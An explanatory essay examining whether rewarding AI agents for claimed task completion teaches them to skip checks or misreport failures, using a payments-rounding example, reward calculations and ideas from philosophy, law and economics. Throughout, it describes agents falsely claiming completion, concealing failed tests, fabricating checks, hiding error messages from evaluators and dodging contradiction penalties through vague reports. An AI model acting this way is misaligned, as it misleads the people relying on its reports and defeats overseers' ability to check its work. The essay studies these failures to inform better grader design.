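# Whether rewarding AI agents for claimed completion teaches them not to check or to misreport what they find

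## The choice an agent faces when reward depends on claiming completion

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, reading files and running commands, and then reports to the person who set the task. Developers improve agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to act as it did in the attempts that scored well. If the score depends on what the final report claims, an agent whose work may contain a mistake can protect its score in two ways. It can skip checking the work and report that the task is done, or it can check, find the mistake and report that the task is done anyway. A developer who wants to prevent these habits needs to know which of them the training strengthens, and the scoring rule alone is not enough to tell.

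### How training changes an agent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, describes agents as systems that use tools, such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface, to pursue goals that users often state in ordinary language. The model itself produces only text. The software around it, called scaffolding, turns some of that text into actions, for instance by running a command the model has written, and returns the output to the model as text. A coding agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times before it writes its report.

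A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final report. Each rollout leaves a log of the commands the agent ran, their output and the messages the agent wrote. Agents do not act the same way every time. Given the same newly edited program, an agent might run the tests in seven rollouts out of ten and go straight to its report in the other three. An agent's *policy* is the set of probabilities of it taking each possible action in each situation. Training changes these probabilities.

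Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, described that change in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In his example, a model makes perhaps a hundred attempts at a maths problem, and three reach the correct answer. Training then makes every step of those three attempts more likely, including any mistakes along the way. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a single number at the end is the only feedback on everything the model did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that reinforcement learning often gives an agent's whole rollout one reward at the end, so it can strengthen an intermediate action that nobody judged separately.

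If an agent writes correct code, does not test it and receives full reward, training reinforces both writing good code and skipping the test. The agent needs no motive for this to happen. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can consistently take actions that lead to high reward without reasoning about reward or even representing it internally.

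### What a grader has to go on

A *grader* is the program, model or person that scores a rollout during training. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, lists the same three kinds and notes that each evaluates only some portion of the log or of the outcome, which is the final state of the agent's surroundings. In its example, a flight-booking agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads the message and never queries the database will give the same score whether or not the reservation exists.

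Programs grade quickly and consistently, but they test only what someone has managed to write down as a rule. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, gives documentation quality as an example of something that is hard to capture in such rules (*Research Update*, 2025). Graders can also miss a simple factual error. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a weekly report that puts a completion rate at 92% when the underlying rows give 78%. The report passes a program that tests whether the file exists, and it can also pass a language model that judges the document as a whole, because such judgments depend partly on presentation.

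Access to the log is of limited help, because the agent's actions determine what goes into it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives an example in which an agent has to install software and a human evaluator sees only a log of its commands' output. The agent can add a few characters to a command so that error messages are discarded before they reach the log. Under some assumptions about the evaluator, training on the evaluator's preferences favours discarding them.

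Developers also deliberately withhold some evidence from graders, including the reasoning that many models write before they act, called a chain of thought (CoT). If this reasoning affected a model's score, the model could learn to make it misleading. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside group Redwood Research, assesses a case in which graders scored this reasoning by accident in some of OpenAI's training. When the reasoning is withheld as intended, a grader may not see the passage where an agent notes that a test failed.

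Smyth and colleagues note that how much a grader can inspect is separate from how detailed its feedback is. A grader can read the full log and still give the whole rollout a single score, while other training schemes score individual steps.

### Paying for the claim and paying for the work

A *completion-based reward* is a training reward that the grader gives when the agent's final report presents the task as done, whether or not it is. A *correctness-based reward* depends on whether the work meets the task's requirements, whatever the report claims. If two agents submit the same faulty program, and one confidently reports it as done while the other admits the fault, the first scores higher under a completion-based reward, but both score nothing under a correctness-based one. A correctness-based reward therefore does not directly reward honesty, but it removes the gain from a false claim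 and gives checking some value whenever the agent can fix the problems it finds.

Developers can unintentionally reward false claims of completion when the grader cannot distinguish finished work from a convincing account of it. This flaw can affect only part of an otherwise sound reward. For example, hidden tests may check whether a program's main function works, while the agent's report determines the score for everything the tests do not cover. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends scoring how well the agent carried out the steps separately from whether it met the user's goal, since a single blended score can credit apparent effort when the user ends up with nothing. The problem is a form of reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as models converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward.

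Smyth and colleagues suggest why the problem would grow with the difficulty of the task. On easy tasks, doing the work and reporting it done usually go together. Harder or more tedious tasks take more effort to do, but no more effort to claim as done. They add that a report which discloses a gap may score below one which claims completeness, so the reward would discourage disclosure. They offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it. OpenAI, which has direct knowledge of its own training, gives a related account in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It says that models may learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward, and that its earlier model o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks when it had not. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats the matter as one of contract design and says that a bonus "buys claims, not work" when it is given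 without verification.

### A rounding change in a payments service

Suppose a company asks an agent to change how its payments service rounds currencies. The service has always rounded to two decimal places. That suits dollars and euros, but the yen has no decimal places in ordinary use and the Kuwaiti dinar has three. The agent rewrites the rounding function, and a few quick tests pass. But refunds go through separate code that the agent has overlooked. That code still rounds to two places, so a customer who paid 4.756 dinars would get back 4.76.

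The project also contains a test suite that takes forty minutes to run. It replays old charges and refunds in every currency, so it would expose the mismatch. Running it is a *check*, an action that would show the agent whether its work is flawed. (Smyth and colleagues use a similar task in their experiments, where an agent reviews a payments service and recommends for or against releasing it.) When the agent finishes its edit, it does not know about the refunds. If the work were sound, the suite would pass and the agent could truthfully report success. Because the work is flawed, the agent's next steps can lead to four endings.

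The agent can *skip and claim*, which means it doesn't run the test suite but still reports that the service now rounds each currency correctly. The grader rewards this report. "Skip" here covers any reason for not running the suite, such as haste, a time limit or a poor sense of what needed testing.

The agent can *check and admit*. It runs the suite, sees the refund tests fail and reports that charges now round correctly but refunds in some currencies do not. This report is useful to the company because an engineer can take over from there. But a grader that rewards only reports of finished work gives the agent no reward for it.

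The agent can *check and misreport*. It runs the suite, sees the same failures and reports that the change is complete. The grader gives it the same reward as if it had skipped the suite, but the work takes forty minutes longer.

The agent can also *check and repair*. It traces the failure to the refund code, corrects it, runs the suite again and truthfully reports success. The grader rewards the agent, and the company gets what it asked for. But this is not always possible. Each new run takes another forty minutes, the agent may reach a limit on time or steps, and the fault may lie in code it has no permission to change.

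### Why the reward alone does not decide the outcome

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described something close to the skipping habit. The agents he worked with were very reluctant to test what they had built from end to end, and tended to write narrow tests they could be confident of passing. He guessed that the models had learned to avoid seeing tests fail because failures had coincided with poor reward during training. He said he was less confident in this observation, and thought poor judgement about software testing explained part of it.

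The guess is plausible, but it assumes the agent would report what it finds. In the payments example, the failed suite doesn't directly lower a completion-based reward. The grader withholds the reward because the agent's report admits the failure. Checking is therefore punished only if the agent would make that admission. An agent that would claim success regardless saves at most forty minutes by skipping the check.

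An agent that doesn't check its work thus has much less reason to misreport, and vice versa. If an agent reports honestly but cannot fix its mistakes, it gains a lot from not checking, while a dishonest agent gains little. Training that rewards claims of completion might therefore produce an agent that doesn't check and never knowingly says anything false, one that tests its work diligently and conceals the results, or one that does some of both. The outcome will depend on how the agent behaved when training began, how much effort a check takes and how often the agent can fix the faults it finds.

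Four quantities describe this choice precisely. Before any check, the work has probability *p* of being flawed. If three in ten changes like this one break something, *p* is 0.3. The rate of skipping, *s*, is the share of rollouts in which the agent claims completion without having run the check. The rate of misreporting, *m*, is the share of failed checks after which the agent claims success anyway. The burden of a check, *k*, is the time and effort of running it, measured in the same units as the reward, so a *k* of 0.05 means that the burden equals a twentieth of the reward for a completed task.

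### What each habit leaves behind

If *p* is again 0.3 and we ignore repairs, an agent that always skips the suite will falsely report success in about three rollouts out of ten, and so will an agent that always runs the suite and always conceals a failure. The company that receives the reports cannot tell these agents apart, and neither can a grader that reads only the reports.

Their logs differ a good deal. When an agent misreports, the log contains the failed refund tests and, some lines later, the statement that the change is complete. A reviewer or a program can detect the contradiction by comparing the two. The test results also remain in the agent's context, the text available to the model as it works, so the agent may disclose them if asked directly. When Greenblatt asked agents that had presented incomplete work as finished, they typically said at once that it was incomplete.

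An agent that skipped the check doesn't know whether it would have failed. If an engineer asks whether refunds work, the agent can only guess or run the test suite. Its log shows no failure, so a reviewer will notice the missing check only if they know it should be there. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) includes a real case of this difficulty, in which an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done" but had sent its code to the wrong copy of the project. None of those tests could have shown the mistake. The log of an agent that skips a check contradicts its report only if the agent also writes that the full suite passed, which would be a *fabricated check*, a claim to have made a check that never took place.

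A developer can deter misreporting by having the grader compare the agent's report with the log and withhold reward when they conflict. If the agent skipped a check, that comparison may find no conflict, so the developer has to run the check or give the agent a reason to run it. Penalizing only contradictions could make matters worse, because an agent can avoid them all by never running the test suite.

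## How not checking, unsupported claims and lies differ

In the payments example, an agent that reports "the service now rounds each currency correctly" is wrong, because the refund code still rounds everything to two decimal places. Whether the report is also a lie depends on what the agent had seen when it wrote the sentence and on how a lie is defined. Researchers use different definitions, so they classify the same rollouts differently. A developer who counts lies can therefore get a very different total for the same agent than one who counts unsupported claims.

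### Lies and contradicted reports

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025, Anthropic's research blog) defines a lie as a statement that the model producing it believes to be false. This is broader than the everyday meaning because the model need not intend to mislead anyone or be aware of the truth at that moment. A model that answers "Toronto" when a user asks for a wrong capital of France counts as lying, as does one that generally knows the capital but names another city in a passing confusion. A wrong answer is treated as a genuine error, not a lie, if the model gives it consistently across many different contexts.

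By this definition, an agent that runs the test suite, sees the refund tests fail and reports the change as complete has lied, even if the failure appeared two hundred steps earlier. An agent that skips the suite and reports completion has not lied as long as it expects its work to be sound, which is reasonable with *p* at 0.3. If nine in ten such changes broke something and the agent had learned this, it would believe its report was probably false, so the report would be a lie even though the agent never ran the suite. The definition does not specify how confident a model must be that its report is false before it counts as believing so.

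Wang and colleagues chose this definition because it covers exactly the false statements that someone could, in principle, detect with access to the model alone. When an agent has skipped the suite, the refund fault falls outside that set, and even examining the model's internal workings would not reveal it.

Establishing what a model believes is hard. Wang and colleagues trained a Claude model to solve maths problems well only when the prompt contained a password. To find out whether the model recognised its wrong answers as wrong, they had it write the user's next message. The imagined user pointed out a mistake after 77% of wrong solutions, but also objected to 40% of correct ones. The researchers accept that a model may hold different beliefs in different contexts, none of which is its "real" belief.

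Smyth and colleagues avoid the problem by defining overclaiming without reference to belief. By their definition, an agent overclaims when it asserts in its final response an action or a level of completion that the evidence in its own context contradicts. They asked agents to review sets of files and sorted the incomplete reviews by whether the agent disclosed the gap, didn't mention it, or explicitly claimed to have read everything. They classify the last two groups as misleading.

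Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, also compare the report with the log, using two yes-or-no judgments. The first is whether the log supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required. The second is whether the report claims or strongly implies completion. A report is unfaithful when the first answer is no and the second is yes. An agent that could not open a required file and used a substitute is still faithful if it clearly discloses the substitution. Xu and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because such a mismatch is not evidence of intent.

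These two standards can give different results when an agent skips the test suite and reports only that the change is complete. Nothing in the log contradicts the report, so it is not an explicit overclaim. It is unfaithful if an edit and a few quick tests do not "support" completion, and reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether they do. Xu and colleagues did not have to settle this because the tools in their experiments either worked normally or were so restricted that the agent could not complete the task as required.

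### Unsupported claims and indifference to truth

An *unsupported claim* goes beyond the speaker's evidence, whether or not it is true. If an agent skips the suite and reports success in ten rollouts, all ten claims are unsupported, although with *p* at 0.3 only about three are false.

Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* is the best-known philosophical account of speech produced with indifference to how things really are, which he calls *bullshit*. One of his examples comes from Fania Pascal, a friend of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. After having her tonsils out, she told Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He objected that she did not know what such a dog feels like. On Frankfurt's reading, Pascal was not lying, because she did feel bad, but Wittgenstein objected to her giving a specific description without caring whether it was accurate.

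Frankfurt argues that liars must think they know the truth, since they have to steer the listener away from it. Bullshitters don't need to think they know the truth, and what they say may even be true. He compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still a fake because of how it was made. Bullshitters hide their lack of interest in whether their statements are true. Frankfurt also thought bullshit was unavoidable whenever circumstances require people to talk without knowing what they are talking about. An agent that has to file a completion report on work it has not tested is in much the same position.

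A claim can be unsupported by the evidence without being bullshit, because bullshit requires the speaker to be indifferent to the truth. For example, an agent might sincerely but mistakenly believe that its quick tests covered refunds. Its report on refunds would be unsupported, but the agent would still care whether it was true.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, built separate measures for the evidence and the attitude. They had a language model judge responses for four forms of bullshit:

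- *Empty rhetoric* is fluent language with no useful content.
- *Paltering* is the use of true statements to create a false impression, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns and omits its high risk.
- *Weasel words* are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement.
- *Unverified claims* are assertions that a model confidently presents as true without sufficient evidence.

Liang and colleagues give an example of an unverified claim in which a shopping assistant tells a customer that a microwave has a quick-start button, even though the assistant's list of features does not specify whether it has one. They found that training on human approval made all four forms more common.

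To check the judge, they recruited 1,200 people, with ten rating each of 30 responses on each form. On unverified claims, the judge matched the majority's verdict 90% of the time. The raters agreed much less with each other, scoring 0.18 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They saw only the question and the answer, so they could not look up what information the assistant had. A reviewer of an agent's report can usually see from the log whether the agent gathered evidence for its claim.

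To measure the attitude, Liang and colleagues devised a *Bullshit Index*. For each statement, they record the model's belief *b*, the probability it gives to the statement being true, and its claim *y*, which is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between belief and claim:

*r* = (mean *b* when *y* = 1 − mean *b* when *y* = 0) ÷ (standard deviation of *b*) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

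Here *q* is the share of statements that the model asserts. Suppose an agent reports 80 of 100 tasks as complete and the other 20 as incomplete. On average, it gives the tasks it reports as complete a 90% chance of being sound and the others a 40% chance, and the standard deviation of its beliefs across all 100 tasks is 0.25. Then *r* is 0.5 ÷ 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.8, and the index is 0.2, which indicates that its reports largely follow its beliefs. If the two averages were equal, *r* would be 0 and the index would be 1, the value for complete indifference. A consistent liar would have an index near 0, as an honest agent would, but its *r* would be near −1 instead of 1.

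The index cannot be calculated for an agent that reports every task as complete, because *y* is never 0. This is true whether the agent skipped all its checks or ran them and hid every failure. Liang and colleagues say the index currently suits fairly simple assistant tasks, and they leave extending it to coding for future work.

### When skipping leads to a false statement

An agent that skips the test suite can still avoid saying anything it knows to be false. But if it writes "done, all tests pass", it fabricates a check. The agent does not know whether refunds work, but it can see from its context that it never ran the suite. Its claim misrepresents what it did, even if the rounding change is perfect.

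| What the agent did and reported | Does the log contradict it? | Is it a lie, in the sense of a statement the agent believes false? |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the suite, saw refund tests fail: "The change is complete." | Yes | Yes |
| Skipped the suite: "The change is complete." | No | No, if the agent expects the work to be sound |
| Skipped the suite: "The change is complete and the full suite passes." | Yes | Yes, if the agent knows it never ran the suite |
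| Skipped the suite: "I changed the rounding but have not run the full suite." | No | No, this is an admission |

Skipping and lying overlap when an agent reports a check it never ran. A fabricated check like this raises *s*, the rate of skipping, but not *m*, which counts only false claims that follow a failed check. An agent could therefore lie in every report and still have an *m* of zero.

Wording can blur the boundary, since "tests pass" may be true of the quick tests but false of the full suite. An engineer who knows the suite exists will probably take the phrase to mean the suite, so the statement is at best paltering (misleading someone with a true statement). If the company told the agent to run the suite before reporting, even "done" on its own implies that it did.

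### Four reasons for leaving a check undone

An agent may not know that the check exists. The payments suite could sit in a folder that the agent never opened. It may also know about the suite and decide that forty minutes is too much to spend on a small change. This is economy, and it can be the right decision when a fault is unlikely or easy to reverse. A third agent is careless: it plans to run the suite after its edit, loses track of the plan and files its report. The remaining reason is *evidence avoidance*, in which the agent skips the check because of what it might show or what that finding would cost. (Motivated reasoning is different, since there the agent has seen the failure and argues itself out of it.)

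All four agents leave the same log, apart from any reasoning they write down. It helps to test whether the agent would check if the result could not lower its reward. A developer could run the task many times under the usual reward, then again after telling the agent that an honest report of failure will earn as much as a report of success. The suite would take forty minutes either way. If the agent skipped it in six rollouts out of ten under the usual reward and in two out of ten under the changed one, the prospect of losing reward would explain the skipping in about four rollouts out of ten. An agent unaware of the suite would skip it just as often in both conditions.

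However, the test can miss avoidance. An agent with no other reason to care about the result will still skip the suite to save forty minutes, even after the threat to its reward is gone, so it will look like an agent that skips only to save time. A developer can tell the two apart by keeping the original reward and making the suite finish in a second. An agent that skipped only to save time would then run the suite, while one that was avoiding the result would still skip it.

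The message about the reward may simply remind a careless agent that the suite exists, so a fair comparison needs a control message that mentions the suite but not the reward. The agent might also not believe what the developer tells it.

Habits are harder to deal with, because an agent can have them without reasoning about reward. If past training made an agent less likely to run long tests because failures reduced its reward, it may keep skipping them whatever a prompt says about reward now. The habit would still result from penalties for finding failures, but only those in past training. To detect this kind of avoidance, a developer would have to train two copies of the agent, one with a reward that failed checks cannot reduce, and compare how often each copy checks.

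### Cases on the border

Suppose the agent runs only tests that are sure to pass, such as charges in dollars and euros, and reports their results accurately. A check must be able to reveal whether the work is flawed, but these tests would pass with or without the refund fault. The agent has therefore skipped the check, and the chance of a flaw remains 30%. Most narrow tests are partial checks. If a test catches one flaw in five, a pass lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 26%, which is hardly enough to justify "the change is complete". The case is also hard to fit into Frankfurt's account, because an agent that picks its tests so that every sentence in its report is true is paying close attention to the truth, yet the report as a whole misleads.

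A second agent starts the suite and stops it after ten minutes. If it has already seen a refund test fail, reporting success is misreporting. If nothing has failed, the agent has done a partial check, whose value depends on the order of the tests. If the refund tests come last, the first ten minutes reveal nothing about refunds. The timing can help identify why the agent stopped. An agent that is saving time will stop clean runs about as often as runs with worrying output, whereas an agent that is avoiding evidence will stop mostly after the first warnings.

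An agent can also delegate a check to a subagent, a second agent that it starts and gives part of the work. Suppose the subagent runs the test suite and writes the failures to a file that the main agent never opens. The main agent has then skipped the check, and if it reports that the suite passes, that is a fabrication. Smyth and colleagues count anything a subagent reads as read by the whole system. That makes sense for measuring how much of a set of files the system covered, but not here, because the main agent writes the report without having seen the result. If the software automatically adds the subagent's answer to the main agent's context, the case is closer to misreporting. The failure is then in the text from which the model produces its report, and Wang and colleagues' definition makes no exception for lapses in attention. If the subagent instead wrongly answers that all tests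 passed and the main agent repeats this in good faith, the claim is unsupported but not necessarily a lie. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that its Opus 5 model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

Finally, an agent may disclose a limitation where no one is likely to see it. It might announce in its final message that the change is complete and write "refund path not verified" in a comment deep in the code. That comment does not count as an admission, because an admission has to be in the final report. A caveat near the end of a long report is harder to classify. Liang and colleagues give a comparable example, in which a model's instructions include the fact that a home automation device has connectivity issues. The model lists five attractive features and only then mentions that "some users have reported occasional connectivity issues". Xu and colleagues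 require clear disclosure, and a sensible way to apply that to a completion report is to ask whether an engineer reading it at normal speed would learn that refunds are untested.

### Whether avoidance is less dishonest than lying

Criminal courts deal with a similar question when a courier takes care not to ask what is in a sealed package. Many offences require knowledge, which the courier lacks, but courts commonly accept *wilful ignorance* instead. According to the excerpt from *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the traditional justification is that deliberately ignoring the facts is as culpable as knowing them. Philosophers call this the equal culpability thesis.

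Gideon Yaffe (2018), a legal philosopher at Yale, defends the thesis by arguing that knowledge matters to guilt because a person who knowingly does harm shows that they give too little weight to other people's interests. He uses a simple formal model to argue that a person who fails to inquire shows exactly the same degree of disregard. By this reasoning, an agent that suspects a refund fault and doesn't run the test suite shows as little regard for customers' money as one that sees the fault and conceals it.

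One objection is that the comparison depends on how strong the suspicion was and how much time or effort the inquiry would have taken. If only one change in a hundred breaks anything, skipping a forty-minute test suite may give customers' interests their proper weight. *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014) similarly argues that the broadest version of the thesis, which many courts have adopted, covers too many cases and that only a restricted version is defensible.

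Another objection is that an agent that skipped the suite is not aware that it is filing a false report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, people are directly to blame for an action only if they are aware that they are performing it. But most philosophers also think that ignorance is no excuse when it is itself blameworthy, though they disagree about when it is. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival views. Volitionists hold that we are to blame for our ignorance only if we were aware that we ought to inform ourselves better, while attributionists hold that we are to blame whenever it comes from a lack of moral concern. A volitionist therefore has grounds to blame the agent if it wrote "I should run the full suite" in its reasoning and then did not, but only an attributionist might blame it if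 the thought never occurred to it.

*A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews experiments in which participants blamed wilfully ignorant people less than those who acted knowingly, but more than those who were ignorant by accident. Participants were also more lenient when the information was hard to obtain.

This ranking seems fair for a single report, because when *p* is 0.3 an unchecked claim is usually true, while a claim that conceals a failed test is false. Over many reports the difference disappears, because an agent that never checks misleads the company as often as one that checks but conceals every failure.

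Frankfurt goes further and calls bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth" than lies. Liars have to keep track of the facts to hide them, whereas people who habitually say whatever suits them may stop paying attention to the facts at all. That is a reasonable worry about an agent that skips checks out of carelessness, but it applies less well to evidence avoidance. An agent that runs every test except the one likely to fail is responding to the truth, much as a liar does, because it needs some idea of where the fault is to avoid it.

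These theories concern people, and whether an AI agent can deserve blame is a separate question. But the work on blame also raises the practical question of what we can infer about how an agent would have acted with information it avoided. Kirfel and colleagues describe how people reason about one another in such cases. Information is useful only if it could change a decision, so people infer that someone who declines it would probably have acted the same way with it. In one experiment, participants judged whether a CEO who had unknowingly launched a harmful product would have launched it even knowing about the harm. They thought this more likely if the CEO had chosen to remain ignorant.

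When an agent is rewarded for claiming completion, a failed check threatens its reward only if it would report the failure. So if a developer's tests show that an agent skips checks to protect its reward, this is some evidence that it would admit a failure if it saw one. The evidence is weaker if the grader compares reports with logs, because an agent that intends to lie then also benefits from keeping failures out of the log. If the grader reads only the report, an engineer could test the inference directly by running the checks, giving the agent the output and seeing what it reports.

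## What each course earns under a completion-based reward

We can compare the agent's courses under a few assumptions. The grader reads only the final report and gives a reward of 1 if the report presents the task as done and 0 if it is an admission. The check always gives the right answer, and the agent cannot repair a fault it finds. Running the check subtracts *k* from the agent's reward, whatever the result. Suppose the rounding change in the payments service is hard and has an even chance of a flaw (*p* = 0.5), and running the forty-minute test suite subtracts a fiftieth of the full reward (*k* = 0.02).

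An agent that skips the suite and claims completion earns 1 every time. An agent that runs the suite and conceals every failure also receives 1 every time, but loses *k* for running the suite, so it earns 1 − *k*, or 0.98. An agent that runs the suite and admits every failure receives 1 only when the work is sound, so it earns 1 − *p* − *k* on average, or 0.48.

Many agents will conceal some failures and admit others. If an agent misreports at rate *m*, checking earns it 1 − *p*(1 − *m*) − *k* on average. Skipping earns 1, so the difference is what the agent gives up by checking:

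cost of checking = *p*(1 − *m*) + *k*

With the figures above, checking lowers a fully honest agent's reward by 0.52. The loss is 0.27 if the agent conceals half of its failures, 0.07 if it conceals nine in ten, and only *k*, or 0.02, if it conceals them all. The fully honest agent therefore gains 26 times as much as the full misreporter by not running the suite.

The size of *k* depends on the training setup. Some setups penalize time or length directly, and others impose a limit that a long test run may use up. If a setup does neither, *k* is zero and a full misreporter earns the same whether it checks or not. If *k* is large, honesty matters less to the comparison between checking and skipping. With *k* at 0.3, checking lowers the honest agent's earnings by 0.8 and the misreporter's by 0.3, so both have a strong reason to skip it.

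The reward an honest agent loses by checking also rises with the chance of a flaw. It loses 0.07 at *p* = 0.05 and 0.92 at *p* = 0.9. An honest agent therefore loses most by running the suite when a flaw is likely, which is when the company would most like it to run. A full misreporter loses 0.02 at either value of *p*.

Concealing a failure raises the agent's reward by 1, but only in rollouts where it has checked and found a fault. If the agent skips the check at rate *s*, these are a share (1 − *s*)*p* of all rollouts, and its average reward is 1 − (1 − *s*)[*p*(1 − *m*) + *k*]. An agent that skips 40% of the time and conceals half of the failures it sees would earn about 0.84 and file a false report in 35% of rollouts. These averages assume the agent's habits are fixed. How training changes those habits also depends on how often the agent tries each course.

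### Relaxing the assumptions

Real graders and checks seldom fit all of these assumptions. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps *p* at 0.5 and *k* at 0.02.

| Change to the assumptions | Skip and claim | Check and misreport | Check and admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| The grader finds half of all flaws in the work itself and pays nothing for those claims | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
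| The check catches only one flaw in five | 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| The agent can repair three in five of the faults it finds, at no cost | 1 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| An admission pays 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

*The grader sees only the report.* Many graders also run hidden tests on the finished work. These tests lower the earnings of both false courses by the same amount, because the refund code is equally broken whether or not the agent knows about it. Even if the grader found every flaw, skipping would earn 0.5 and both kinds of checking would earn 0.48. A false claim would then gain nothing, but an agent that could not repair its work would still do slightly better not to look. (A grader that also reads the log is another matter.)

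The calculation so far assumes that checks are accurate. If they aren't, an honest agent's reward depends on how often the check reports a failure, not on how often the work is flawed. A test that catches one flaw in five reports a failure in only 10% of rollouts here, so running it lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.12, compared with 0.52 for an accurate test. An honest agent therefore does better under this reward with weak tests than with good ones, which would fit Greenblatt's tentative observation about narrow tests. False alarms, by contrast, lower the agent's reward. If a suite catches every flaw but also fails on one in ten sound changes, an agent that believes and reports the results earns 0.43, losing reward for some work that was fine.

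Economists have found that sellers also tend to favour easy tests. *Test Design* concludes that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail certification is likely to dominate the market, and that a social planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass.

*Repair earns nothing extra.* Fixing the refund fault helps the company, but it only returns the agent to the reward it would have had by never looking. If the agent could repair every fault with no effort, it would earn 0.98, the same as the full misreporter, because only the claim of completion is rewarded.

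*Admitting failure earns nothing.* A grader might give partial credit for a useful account of what went wrong, which would narrow the gap. But even if admissions earned as much as claims, the agent would still lose *k* by checking. Other graders might score an admitted failure below zero. If that score were −0.5, the honest checker would earn 0.23.

None of these changes on its own makes checking earn more than skipping. In three of them, an unchecked claim still earns the full reward, so checking can't add to it. With hidden tests, an unchecked claim earns less, but the agent can do nothing useful with what a check finds. Combining hidden tests with repair can make checking earn more. If the grader finds half of all flaws and the agent can repair three in five, an honest checker earns 0.78 and an agent that skips checking earns 0.75. However, an agent that repairs what it can and conceals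 the rest earns 0.88, so this combination encourages checking but not honest reporting.

### A penalty that falls only on contradicted claims

A developer who reads some logs and finds agents concealing failed tests will probably want to penalize that directly. If the grader deducts λ whenever the agent's own evidence contradicts its claim, checking and misreporting earns 1 − *k* − *p*λ. With λ at 0.6, this is 0.68, down from 0.98. Skipping the check still earns 1, because the log then contains no evidence that contradicts the claim.

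With the penalty, a full misreporter loses 0.32 by checking instead of 0.02, but lying still earns more than honesty. An agent that sees a failed test gets 1 − 0.6, or 0.4, if it claims success anyway, and nothing if it admits the failure. Admitting the failure earns more only when λ exceeds 1. At λ = 1.2, for example, the misreporter earns 0.38 and the honest checker 0.48. Any agent that has already run the suite then does better by reporting honestly, as the developer wanted. But an agent that responds by admitting its failures now loses 0.52 by checking, so if only knowing lies are penalised, it has as much reason as any honest agent to avoid the suite.

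λ is an average deduction, so a grader that notices only half of all contradictions has to deduct 1.2 each time to make λ equal to 0.6. The grader can't notice contradictions from the report alone. Smyth and colleagues had to work out from the record of tool calls which files' contents had reached the agent, then give that list to a model that judged the report. They also found that in 100 file reviews by Claude Opus 5, 36 reports were misleading about coverage, and all 36 explicitly claimed a complete review. In 100 reviews by Grok-4.6, 62 reports were misleading, but only eight made that claim, and the other 54 didn't mention the gap. A penalty for explicit contradictions would have caught every misleading report by Claude Opus 5 but only about one in eight of those by Grok-4.6. An agent can therefore also avoid such a penalty by neither claiming a complete review nor mentioning the gap.

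The penalty does deter agents from fabricating checks, since these would contradict the log too. An agent that skips the check is safest reporting only that "the change is complete", without saying how it knows.

### A trained reluctance to lie

Developers also train models to be honest, often separately from the training that improves them at tasks. Suppose this leaves an agent unwilling to say things it believes to be false, even when a lie would earn more reward. This affects the comparison in much the same way as a grader's deduction would. The agent misreports less often, so checking puts it at a greater disadvantage. If its misreporting rate, *m*, drops from 0.9 to 0.1, checking leaves it 0.47 worse off instead of 0.07.

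Honesty training could leave the company worse off. An agent that always runs the test suite and conceals 90% of failures files a false report in 45% of rollouts. If training ends the concealment but the agent then stops running the suite, half of its reports are false. None of these reports is a knowing lie, but the agent's logs no longer contain failed tests for an engineer to find.

This result assumes an agent that is honest only in the narrow sense of not saying things it knows are false. An agent might also be unwilling to claim anything it has no evidence for. If such an agent skips the suite, it reports that the refunds are untested and earns nothing. If it runs the suite, it can truthfully claim completion half the time and earns 0.48. This agent can earn something only by checking, even under the same flawed reward. So it matters a good deal whether honesty training teaches a model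 only to avoid stating known falsehoods or also to avoid claims it has no evidence for. A model that learned only the first would have the strongest reason to skip the suite.

### Sellers who must disclose what they find

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. A seller can often test a product before selling it, and the law may or may not require the seller to tell buyers the result. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that such a law has a paradoxical effect: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

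The reason is how buyers interpret silence. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) surveys the theory, including its best-known result, unravelling. If sellers know their own quality and can prove it for free, the best seller will disclose it to stand out. The second-best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on, until buyers conclude that any silent seller has the worst product. A seller who could easily test but says nothing invites the same conclusion. Under a mandatory rule, buyers who trust the rule infer that a silent seller has not tested, so they treat the product as average. A seller can therefore avoid being thought the worst by not testing.

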